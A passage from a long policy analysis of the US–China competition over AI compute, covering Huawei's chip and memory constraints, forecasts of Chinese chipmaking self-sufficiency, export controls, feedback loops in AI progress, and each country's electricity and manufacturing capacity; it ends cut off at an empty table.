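Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. SMIC would need about one month to make the dies for 300,000 of these chips, even at a yield of 12.5 percent. They estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million of the chips if it had enough memory. This is the best evidence that memory, rather than the supply of processor dies, was limiting Chinese production.

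Huawei has got around part of the shortage. It stockpiled foreign HBM, which will probably run out in 2026. It also designed a version of the Ascend 950 that seems to use slower memory, similar to that in phones and laptops. Epoch AI estimates that half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips Huawei will make in 2026 will be this version. These chips work well for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, but less well for generating the answer, because the chip has to fetch large amounts of data from memory for every new word.

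Packaging is less of a problem. TSMC leads here too, but Chinese companies such as JCET have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Huawei is relying on this experience to make each of its next two generations of Ascend chips twice as fast as the one before. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20 percent more transistors in the same area, so most of the gain will have to come from putting more silicon into each package. Huawei also plans to connect up to 8,192 chips in one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. This can make up for weak chips on some tasks, but it doesn't increase the total compute Huawei can produce.

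### Why estimates of Chinese output differ

Estimates of how much compute American companies will produce in 2026 range from 26 to about 200 times Huawei's output. IFP counts chips from all American designers, in B300-equivalents, while Epoch AI counts only Nvidia's, in H100-equivalents.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | American side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all kinds of memory | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 23 million | 26 to 1 |
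| Bloomberg, cited by IFP | 160,000 B300-equivalents | 6.89 million | 43 to 1 |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by IFP | 62,000 B300-equivalents | 6.89 million | 111 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 H100-equivalents | 23 million | about 200 to 1 |

The estimates differ mostly because of which memory they include. IFP counts a B300 as a little under four H100s, which makes Epoch AI's higher figure for Huawei about 230,000 B300-equivalents. Excluding chips that use slower memory lowers that figure to about 130,000, which is within IFP's range. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM could support 240,000 chips, close to IFP's 275,000 and SemiAnalysis's 250,000 to 300,000. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because Epoch AI's model starts from SemiAnalysis's wafer count and IFP's figure is exactly the middle of SemiAnalysis's range.

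SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025, but Huawei now seems likely to make almost twice as many. SemiAnalysis therefore underestimated how well Huawei could work around the shortage. The total computing power of Huawei's output is growing by only about 60 percent, because the new chips are weaker than the 910C. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had already reported this drop in performance, based on Huawei's published plans.

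More memory alone will not close the gap. Epoch AI breaks the difference between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM into two factors:

gap in compute = gap in usable memory × gap in compute per gigabyte of memory

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it has about 200 times as much total compute. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as CXMT expands. But it also expects Nvidia's chips to improve faster than Huawei's, widening the gap in compute per gigabyte to 9 times, so Nvidia would still have about 100 times as much total compute. Chip quality would then matter almost as much as memory. Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth, which is important for running models, is smaller and is expected to fall from 71 times to 32 times over the same period.

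Epoch AI also describes an optimistic case for 2030, in which China expands its memory factories very quickly and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would still be less than Nvidia makes in 2026. Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would have to reach about one million in 2028, then roughly quadruple in 2029 and again in 2030. Nvidia's output is on course to double in each of those two years, as in 2026 to 2028, if its suppliers can keep up.

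Low production matters less if China pools its chips, as the AI Futures Project assumed it would. Huawei's output in 2026 would be enough for a cluster of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, if one lab could get most of it. But CSIS expects a single frontier model to require millions of chips by 2030, and thinks a mixture of imported, smuggled and domestic chips will no longer be enough at that scale. Pooling could therefore help China if advanced AI arrives early, but if it arrives in the 2030s, China will need a large chip industry.

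### When could China do without foreign suppliers?

Forecasts of Chinese self-sufficiency range from the early 2030s to the 2040s, partly because they refer to different milestones. For example, China could make many 7 nm chips with its own DUV machines long before it has EUV machines.

In spring 2025, the AI Futures Project predicted that China might make significant numbers of homegrown chips in the early 2030s if the United States kept enforcing its export controls poorly. The project expected this to take until the late 2030s if the United States enforced the controls strictly and extended them to chipmaking equipment and components.

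Low and colleagues made a more detailed forecast in June 2026, using two methods based on how long the same work took ASML and its customers. The first adds the time the world's chip industry needed to develop a technology to the year China started. EUV took 23 years, from 1997 to 2020, and China started seriously in 2015 or 2021, so it would finish in 2038 or 2044. The second matches China's best machine to an old ASML one and adds the years ASML's machine was from commercial production. They think the Shenzhen prototype of 2025 resembles ASML's test machines of 2006 or 2008, which were 14 or 12 years away from commercial production of 5 nm chips, so China would reach that point between 2037 and 2039. The same methods give 2032 to 2038 for making 7 nm chips at scale with Chinese DUV machines.

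| Milestone | Date | Forecast and main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| First chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 to 2030 | Beijing's target and Reuters' sources; the prototype's remaining problems are solvable soon |
| Many homegrown chips | Early 2030s | AI Futures Project; weak export controls |
| Many homegrown chips | Late 2030s | AI Futures Project; strict controls that include equipment |
| 7 nm chips at scale with Chinese DUV | 2032 to 2038 | Low and colleagues; China needs as long as ASML and its customers |
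| 5 nm chips at scale with Chinese EUV | 2037 to 2044 | Low and colleagues; the same |

China could develop EUV lithography faster than ASML did because it knows which approach works. ASML tried using xenon to generate the light before settling on tin, and China can skip that step. Chinese firms have also hired former ASML employees and taken apart its older machines, and the state is paying for research that private suppliers might not risk. But Chinese suppliers have much less experience than ASML's. Even for DUV, the older technology, Chinese companies make less than 1 percent of the photoresist they need, which is the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Chipmakers have also been reluctant to test inferior Chinese machines in their factories, though Beijing now requires new factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic firms.

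AI might speed up the work, since it can write the machines' software and simulate experiments. ASML and TSMC will also have access to AI, and probably better models.

The news from the second half of 2026 hardly changes the forecast. If China's DUV machines of 2026 are like ASML's of 2008, and China advances at the same pace, it would have a machine built for 7 nm chips in about seven years and produce those chips commercially, as TSMC did, in about ten. That gives 2033 to 2036, within the range Low and colleagues had already predicted. The Swiss bank UBS is more optimistic about DUV and expects China to produce immersion machines in large numbers within two to five years, by 2031 at the latest, but thinks EUV machines are unlikely within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

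UBS may be right about DUV, because SMIC already makes 7 nm chips on ASML's machines, whereas the industry still had to work out how to make them when ASML's machines reached this stage. Predictions of early Chinese EUV production are more doubtful. CSIS reported that Huawei was aiming for volume production with EUV by 2027, but with a year to go, the known prototype has not made a chip.

Huawei hopes to do without EUV for longer by stacking two or more processor dies. It expects to match the performance of the industry's 1.4 nm chips by 2031, according to Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026). Huawei will use the technique first in its phone chips and only in 2030 in its AI chips.

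Yield is again the problem, because a stack works only if both dies do. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from two phone chips would work, but only 1 or 2 percent of those made from two very large dies. Huawei could improve yield by testing dies before stacking them and by using smaller ones. Even if it succeeds, stacking will probably not let it catch up, because Nvidia plans to stack more advanced dies in 2028.

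### What a war over Taiwan would do

A war or blockade would stop most deliveries of new AI chips, but the chips already in data centres would keep working. The effect on who leads would therefore depend on how many chips each country already had and how many it could still make.

If a war stopped chip production in Taiwan in the 2020s, the United States would lose more new chips than China, but it would probably keep its lead for several years. Suppose the war began at the start of 2028. If Nvidia's output grows steadily from 2026 to 2028, as Epoch AI expects, it will have made about 70 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2027. If American buyers got three quarters of them, the share IFP assumes, they would have over 50 million. Huawei would make about one million in 2028 using Chinese memory. Even if its output then quadrupled every year, its total from 2028 on would not pass 50 million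 until 2031.

China's output would probably suffer as well. SMIC makes its advanced chips on ASML's machines, and Chinese factories rely on Japan for parts and photoresist. The Netherlands and Japan would presumably stop supplying and repairing the equipment. China would also lose the Nvidia chips its companies now import, smuggle or rent, since those come from Taiwan.

A war in the 2030s would be much worse for the United States if China could make its own chips by then. In the example where Chinese compute grows 2.5-fold every year and American compute doubles, the United States has 2.6 times as much compute as China at the end of 2031, and China catches up in early 2036. If a war at the end of 2031 stopped American growth while China kept growing at the same rate with domestic chips, China would catch up about a year after the war began.

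These examples assume that the United States gets no new chips, which is too pessimistic. TSMC has factories in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel can make advanced chips outside Taiwan. Unless the war spread, South Korea would still produce memory, so American companies would have enough memory but too few processor dies, the opposite of Huawei's problem in 2026. A blockade of a few months would mainly delay deliveries. The destruction of TSMC's factories in Taiwan could set back production for years, and the harm to the United States would depend on how much advanced production had already moved elsewhere.

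## Do export controls prolong the American lead or shorten it?

American export controls probably prolong the American lead if advanced AI arrives by about 2030, because they keep China from buying most of the chips it wants. If advanced AI arrives later, their effect on the lead is less clear. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips have to rely on Huawei's, and their money could help China build a stronger chip industry by the 2030s than it would otherwise have had.

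### How the controls developed

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first broad controls in October 2022, restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The controls also extended beyond American companies and drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will, according to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay critical of the policy.

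Nvidia then sold China weaker chips that stayed under the performance limits. In November 2023, BIS changed the limits to cover more chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that BIS also began to require licences for sales to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, including a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore.

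The Trump administration changed direction on chip sales to China several times in 2025. In April, it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits. It allowed limited sales again later that year, but Chinese regulators then told companies not to buy the chip. In November, Trump refused to let Nvidia sell the B30A, which would have had half the performance of the flagship B300 at about half the price. A month later, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the administration decided to allow sales of the H200, a previous-generation chip almost six times as powerful as the H20.

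Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell the H200 to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. One condition, listed in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, is that the computing power an exporter sends to China must not exceed half of what goes to American customers.

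Chinese companies could still rent better chips in foreign data centres. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that renting was still legal in August 2026 and that a US agency was only studying it.

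A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's arithmetic speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with), or about 760 H100s or 200 B300s. Data centres that work together as one system are counted together. Operators already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing future shipments. The rule also requires licences for sending AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

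Congressional leaders plan to add three export control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The administration already refuses to license Blackwell sales to China, so the ban would mainly prevent it from reversing that policy.

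### How Chinese companies get compute anyway

Legal imports have been China's largest source of AI chips. CSIS projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, with 2.7 million designed by Nvidia to comply with the controls then in force and 1.9 million from Huawei. The Huawei chips also relied on foreign parts. According to IFP, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

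The researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, and gave a 90 percent chance that the figure would fall between 150,000 and 600,000.

| Source of chips | Share of the total | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H200s imported legally | About 60 percent | 190,000 |
| Huawei chips made in China | About 25 percent | 80,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made abroad through proxies | About 15 percent | 50,000 |

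A proxy is a company that orders chips from a foreign factory for Huawei without saying who they are for. The November rule makes using a proxy harder too, because it leaves factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not meant for a data centre.

Grunewald made the forecast before the summer, and its largest item depended on how many H200s Washington would license and Beijing would let companies buy. The forecast also leaves out chips that companies rent rather than own, which may add almost as much compute as all the others together. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rents a cluster in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle, and Grunewald expected it alone to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by summer 2026.

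American buyers were on course to get about 5.2 million B300-equivalents in 2026, according to IFP's figures. That is 16 times Grunewald's total for China, or about 9 times if ByteDance's whole cluster is counted as new Chinese compute.

### What a ban or a sale does to China's supply

IFP's estimate that a full ban would give the United States 31 times as much new compute as China assumes that nobody smuggles any chips. American companies produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, three quarters go to American buyers, and China gets only the 167,000 it makes itself:

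0.75 × 6.89 million / 0.167 million ≈ 31

If smugglers diverted 4 percent of American production, they would bring China about 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than the country makes itself, and the ratio would fall to between 11 and 12. A poorly enforced ban is therefore worth much less. Grunewald's figure for smuggling and proxies together is less than a fifth as high, perhaps partly because companies that can buy H200s legally have less need to smuggle.

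With B30A sales, the American advantage would have been less than 4 to 1. China would have acquired about 1.3 million B300-equivalents, nearly eight times as many as under a perfectly enforced ban. If chip factories could not have raised output to meet the extra demand, about a sixth of American production would have gone to China, leaving less for American buyers. In IFP's most extreme case, where every American chip company sells freely, China would have acquired 1.1 times as much compute as the United States.

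H200s are less attractive than B30As. IFP estimates that a Chinese lab would pay about 50 percent more for a training cluster made from H200s than an American lab pays for an equally powerful one made from B300s. Unrestricted H200 sales would still have reduced the American advantage to between 6.7 to 1 and 1.2 to 1, depending on Chinese demand and on whether American labs use a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic that the H200 doesn't support. Grunewald expected much smaller sales than in these unrestricted cases. IFP favours strict controls, but its figures are detailed enough for others to check how each assumption affects the results.

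### What Chinese labs lose without rented chips

Moonshot has reportedly tried to get round the controls in several ways. In July 2026, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused it of acquiring servers with banned Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a deal for 32 such servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company also looked for chips in European data centres.

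The November rule had a quick effect. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia the same week, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

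The effect of less frequent releases on the American lead would depend on how much each model improves. If one yearly model brought as much progress as two half-yearly ones do now, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, adding three months to the company's average lag. If each release brought only as much progress as before, a company that now keeps pace with the frontier would fall another six months behind every year. Both estimates assume that Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, which is its worst case.

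Its rival Z.ai may also have to delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, until at least early 2027. The Business Times attributes part of the delay so far to American labs' measures against distillation, so chips don't account for all of it. Z.ai has also released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with a new design, which it says matches models three to four times its size. Efficiency gains like this could make up for some of the missing compute.

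Chinese labs could try to stay below the new threshold by spreading their work over many small data centres. But replacing ByteDance's cluster would take about 1,250 data centres with 200 B300s each, and linking them to train one model would make them count as a single data centre. Asian data centres have begun to look for American customers to replace Chinese ones, so American companies may also gain some of the compute that China loses.

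### When a ban could start to help China

A ban on chip sales reduces Chinese compute immediately, while any boost to China's own production takes years to make up for the loss. An example shows how the effect could change sign with the arrival date. Suppose Washington can either allow B30A sales or enforce a perfect ban. With sales, China starts with 7.7 times as much new compute as under the ban, and both its imports and its own production double every year. Under the ban, its own production grows by a larger factor, g. China's new compute under the ban then catches up with what it would have had with sales after

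t = ln 7.7 / ln (g / 2)

years.

| Yearly growth of Chinese production under a ban | Year in which the ban starts to raise China's new compute |
|---|---|
| Triples | 2031 |
| Grows 2.5-fold | 2035 |
| Grows 2.25-fold | 2043 |
| Doubles, as it would with sales | Never |

China's total compute takes about a year longer to catch up in the first two cases, because China also has to make up for the years when it added little compute.

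If advanced AI arrived in 2028 or 2029, the ban would help the United States in all four cases. In the first case, the United States would have about four times as much new compute as China in 2031, either with the ban or with sales. After that, the ratio would stay at about 4 to 1 with sales as long as both sides kept doubling, but with the ban China would catch up in new compute in 2035. A ban could therefore protect the American lead for several years but eventually end it.

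Nobody knows how much a ban speeds up Chinese production, which weakens the example. Epoch AI's forecast has Huawei's output with Chinese memory almost tripling every year until 2028, but it already assumes controls, so it doesn't show what would happen without them. Chip controls could also become more effective by 2030, when CSIS expects China's mix of chip sources to fall short.

### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

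The Cairo Review argues that the controls have failed to hold back Chinese AI, citing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models and Huawei's efforts to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. Huawei has replaced an American product before, turning to its own operating system, HarmonyOS, after American restrictions in 2019 affected its use of Google's Android. CSIS thinks chip-design software will be harder to replace, because HarmonyOS was based on open-source programs, while Huawei has to develop design software almost from scratch.

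DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that the controls failed, because nobody knows what it would have achieved with more chips. Chinese technology companies have repeatedly called the shortage of AI chips their biggest bottleneck, according to IFP.

The Cairo Review also estimates that the controls have cost American and allied companies hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving them less money for research. This could weaken the Western chip industry in the long run, but the losses matter less to Nvidia as long as other customers want every chip it can make. Equipment makers have more to lose, because China was expected to spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, more than half as much as the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined.

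Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made domestic production a goal of Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015. SMIC also began making 7 nm chips in 2022, so it must have started work on them before that year's controls. However, American pressure had already led the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019.

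Beijing's drive for domestic chips came before the export controls, but the controls may still have strengthened it. A government can want domestic chips for years while its companies keep buying better foreign ones. Controls take away that choice, which gives Chinese chipmakers customers who will pay for their products and find the faults.

IFP offers a stronger reply. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet current demand, so extra customers would not increase its output much. Beijing also creates demand for domestic chips regardless of American policy, for example by restricting foreign chips in critical infrastructure. In 2025 it stopped purchases of the H20 even though Washington was willing to allow sales, which supports this view. IFP concedes that this may have been a bargaining tactic to get better chips, and that China could not sustain such a ban for long without falling further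 behind.

This reply is strongest for the next few years. A memory shortage limits Huawei's production now, but China's memory makers are expanding. Once they can supply enough, sales could limit Huawei's growth instead, and a ban on Nvidia's chips would then help it more. If advanced AI arrives in the mid-2030s, the critics may be right about chip sales.

Controls on chipmaking equipment are less likely to backfire than bans on chip sales, because they limit how many chips China can make no matter how many customers Huawei has. They give Chinese toolmakers more business, but those companies have the furthest to catch up. The later of the AI Futures Project's two dates for homegrown chips assumed strict equipment controls. IFP recommends barring all exports to China of the immersion DUV machines needed to make advanced AI chips. This would make little difference if advanced AI arrived in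 2028, but it could prolong the American lead in the 2030s, even if bans on chip sales eventually shortened it.

### Does chip policy matter at any arrival date?

The policy researcher David Manheim has argued that policies on where chips are made come too late if advanced AI arrives soon and matter little if it arrives late. New chip factories and power stations take years to build, so they can't affect who has the most compute before 2028. If AI develops gradually, adding perhaps 1 to 5 percentage points to yearly economic growth by 2030, people everywhere will have access to good models long before differences in growth give any country a decisive advantage. The countries that use AI best will then gain most, so a country that lets its factories use AI agents would benefit more than one that makes the chips but restricts their use.

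Manheim also doubted that governments could keep chips away from buyers willing to pay for them. In his view, a ban works like a large tax. It raises the price and encourages smuggling but can't stop the trade. He compared it to the sanctions on Russian oil, which have not prevented Russia from selling it.

A critic who works on chip export policy replied that the same example shows why imperfect controls are useful. Russia had to sell its oil for about $15 to $20 a barrel less than the world price in 2024 and 2025. Chip controls only have to keep enough chips out of China for long enough. They should also be easier to enforce than oil sanctions, because a few companies control the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The critic thought the controls would matter most if advanced AI arrives before 2035, and agreed that China could catch up considerably after that.

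Manheim accepted some of these objections. He agreed that dividing the possibilities into early and late arrivals was too simple, and that if AI arrived in two to six years, it would matter a great deal which companies had the technical lead. He also came to think that where chips are made mattered more than he had assumed. Buyers can't fully check a finished chip for hidden security flaws, so American and Chinese companies will not treat each other's chips as interchangeable with their own.

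Grunewald persuaded Manheim to change his conclusion further. Grunewald argued that a new AI chip takes about one and a half to two years to design, and a factory takes two to three years to build in Taiwan or about four in Arizona, so decisions made now could affect who has compute in five or six years. Manheim replied that TSMC's Arizona factory took five years from announcement to first chips. He still didn't think production policy would matter much, but he agreed that export controls probably would.

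The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because the two kinds of policy take effect at very different speeds. Moonshot dropped its Indonesian deal in the week Washington announced the remote access rule. Judging by these construction times, a factory announced at the end of 2026 would produce its first chips between the end of 2028 and the end of 2031. That would be too late if advanced AI arrives in 2028, but the factory could produce chips for several years before an arrival in 2035.

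## Whom do electricity, industry, population and economic growth favour if AI arrives late?

China would benefit more from its power stations and factories if advanced AI arrived late, though an ageing population and slower growth would offset part of that advantage. Industry will matter more if takeoff requires many more chips, because that would favour the country that builds fastest. If better software is enough, the country with the best models and the most chips will lead.

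### The three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), another Forethought study, describes three ways AI could speed up its own improvement. In the software loop, AI finds better ways to train and run models, and the improved models find still better ones. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so each new chip can do more. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do the mining, construction and factory work needed to make more chips, which then run more AI.

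Davidson and colleagues give rough estimates for each loop. Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra hardware.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone makes progress accelerate | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50 percent | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to print new chips | 65 percent | 10^6-fold |
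| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80 percent | 10^5-fold, using energy available on Earth |

Progress accelerates if each improvement helps AI research more than it uses up the easy discoveries. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Once AI does all the research, a doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce, so each doubling takes

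2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Above r = 1, the doublings get faster. The study uses an estimate of 1.2, which would make each doubling about 11 percent quicker than the last. But the range around that estimate is 0.4 to 3.6, and at 0.4 each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, so progress would soon slow down.

The production loop has a better chance of accelerating because it depends less on new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, as long as raw materials last. If the robots also improve, output more than doubles.

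### Who gains from each loop

A software takeoff would favour whoever already had the most chips and the best algorithms, which today means American companies. The takeoff could be over in months, while a chip factory takes years to build, so a rival with empty land and plenty of electricity could do little with them before it ended.

The chip technology loop would also favour the United States, but American companies would depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to turn new designs into chips. Mining, construction and power generation would matter too if takeoff depended on chip production. Davidson and colleagues think China and Saudi Arabia could expand these industries quickly because they have strong industrial bases and permissive regulation. They add that authoritarian governments may be able to keep savings rates higher, which would pay for more construction.

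Their figures support China's case less than this suggests. They put the chance of acceleration at 50 percent with software alone, 75 percent with chip technology added, and 90 percent with all three loops. This implies a 25 percent chance that acceleration needs chip technology but not chip production, and a 15 percent chance that it needs chip production too. If software alone is too weak, the research of America's allies is therefore more likely to be decisive than how fast China can build. These figures leave out regulation and war, and they don't depend on the arrival date.

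### Why a late arrival makes chip production more important

A late arrival probably raises that 15 percent. If finding better algorithms gets harder quickly, AI will take longer to become capable of research, and the software loop will be weaker when it starts. By 2040, researchers will also have made many of the easier software improvements, leaving fewer for AI to find.

Robots will probably also be better by then. In 2028, AI could plan a chip factory, but people would have to build it. If robots can do much of the building by 2040, the production loop could start soon after the software loop instead of many years later.

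A software takeoff could still happen in 2040. Davidson and colleagues point out that even if AI automated software and chip research on the same day, software would improve first because its delays are shorter. Whoever had the most chips in 2040 would then lead. Industry would have helped determine who had those chips, but its contribution would have come before the takeoff.

Industry matters most in the study's gradual scenario, where software and chip research are too weak to accelerate progress by themselves. Takeoff then starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as factories multiply, so a country that started behind would have years to build.

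### China adds far more power capacity

China added 543 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity in 2025, including 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). The total is about twice Germany's entire capacity. The United States added 53 GW that year and planned to add 86 GW in 2026, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

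The ten-to-one ratio exaggerates how much more electricity China gains each year. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and many Chinese plants run well below capacity. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports that capacity grew by 10.9 percent in the year to October 2026, but the average plant ran for 2,406 hours in the first ten months, 214 fewer than a year earlier. These figures imply that output grew by only about 2 percent, close to the official figure of 1.8 percent for large producers.

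China is also adding generating capacity more slowly. Its total rose 10.9 percent to 4,160 GW in those twelve months, an increase of about 410 GW. That is a quarter less than it added in 2025, but still almost five times what American developers planned to add in 2026.

China also has a much larger power system. According to S&P Global, it used more than 10 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and opened four ultra-high-voltage lines, which carry power between distant provinces. American power plants were forecast to generate about 4.4 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation Near 4,390 Billion Kilowatthours in 2026* (2026). In 2000, China generated a third as much electricity as the United States.

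Nuclear power could widen the gap in the 2030s. In the Freedom Frequency essay, Dan Wang counts 39 nuclear plants under construction in China and none in the United States. Unlike solar panels, nuclear plants run day and night, which suits data centres.

### When electricity becomes the limit

A country can run only as many AI chips as it has power for, and extra power is useless to AI without chips:

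chips in use = the smaller of chips owned and (power available ÷ power per chip)

China is short of chips, so its spare electricity does little for its AI industry today. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, runs about 100,000 recent Nvidia chips on a little over 200 megawatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. Grunewald expected China to acquire the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. Even if China's older chips used three times as much electricity for the same work, they would need only about 2 gigawatts.

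The roughly 5.2 million B300-equivalents going to American buyers in 2026 would need about 10 GW to run day and night. Of the 86 GW of planned American capacity, 51 percent is solar, 14 percent is wind and 28 percent is batteries, which only store power. If solar farms produce 25 percent of their maximum on average, wind farms 35 percent and the remaining plants 60 percent, the new capacity would supply about 19 GW, and the new chips could use more than half of that.

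Power supply would tighten further if chip purchases kept growing. Suppose each year's new American chips provide twice as much compute as the previous year's, and chips do 40 percent more work per watt each year. The power needed for each year's new chips then grows by 43 percent a year, reaching about 15 GW in 2027 and 21 GW in 2028. Unless the United States built more plants or ran old ones for longer, by 2028 the year's new data centres would need the entire output of that year's new plants.

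Electricity would not hold China back until later, in about 2032, even with very fast chip growth. If China's new compute tripled every year and efficiency improved at the same rate, its new chips would need about 90 GW in 2031 and 190 GW in 2032. If new plants ran at the current Chinese average, 410 GW of new capacity could supply about 135 GW.

These dates depend heavily on the assumed growth rates, but they fit what forecasters and companies have said. The AI Futures Project expected the United States to find enough power for a takeoff in 2027 or 2028 and thought energy would favour China in the 2030s. Some American companies are already short of power, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called it a bigger problem than chip supply.

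### Can the United States build power faster?

American AI companies can afford more expensive electricity, so their main problem is how long it takes to get it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, not including China. In the United States, a one-year delay would cost the owner about $550 million over the life of the data centre, while doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. An owner should therefore be willing to pay twice the usual price for electricity to open a year earlier.

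New power plants took an average of five years to connect to the American grid in 2023, compared with less than two between 2000 and 2007. Large transformers, which change the voltage so that power can travel long distances, take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five. Many data-centre developers generate power from gas on site instead, which can save a year or more. But the turbine maker GE Vernova is sold out through 2028, and the largest data centres need more power than on-site turbines can easily supply.

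After its auction of supply for 2028 and 2029, PJM, which runs the largest American power grid, was already 6.8 GW short of what it needs for reliable service, EconoTimes reports. Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, reports that demand from data centres on this grid could grow by 70 GW by 2038. PJM wants to hold an extra auction to bring in new plants.

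The quickest remedy may be to use existing plants better. Grid operators build for the hours of highest demand, so most of the time they have capacity to spare. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could support 110 GW of new data centres if these cut their grid use 1 percent of the time. Texas lets new plants connect before all the grid upgrades are complete, so connecting takes two to three years there, instead of the five to seven typical elsewhere in the country.

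Political opposition could undo some of these gains. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, where developers have found it easy to build, have proposed bills to block new data centres. Chinese officials can override local opposition much more easily.

Electricity shortages are likely to hurt the American position most if advanced AI arrives between about 2028 and the early 2030s, when the easy sites and spare turbines would be gone but many plants planned in 2026 would not yet be running. The United States could solve the problem by 2040 if it chose to, since 14 years is enough time to build plants, transmission lines and transformer factories. China's lead in electricity would have lasting value only if the United States kept building slowly.

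### Factories and robots

China's lead in manufacturing is smaller than its lead in new power capacity, but it has grown quickly. Cargoson's *Quanto vale a indústria de manufatura global?*, a compilation by a software company, puts China's share of world manufacturing at 27.7 percent in 2024 and the United States' share at 17.3 percent. In 2005, the United States led with 21.8 percent to China's 9.5 percent. Voronoi's *China Is the World's Manufacturing Superpower* cites United Nations figures that put China's share at 29 percent in 2023.

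China installs far more industrial robots than any other country. It installed 354,000 in 2025, 59 percent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The United States, the second-largest market, installed almost 38,500.

| Measure | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
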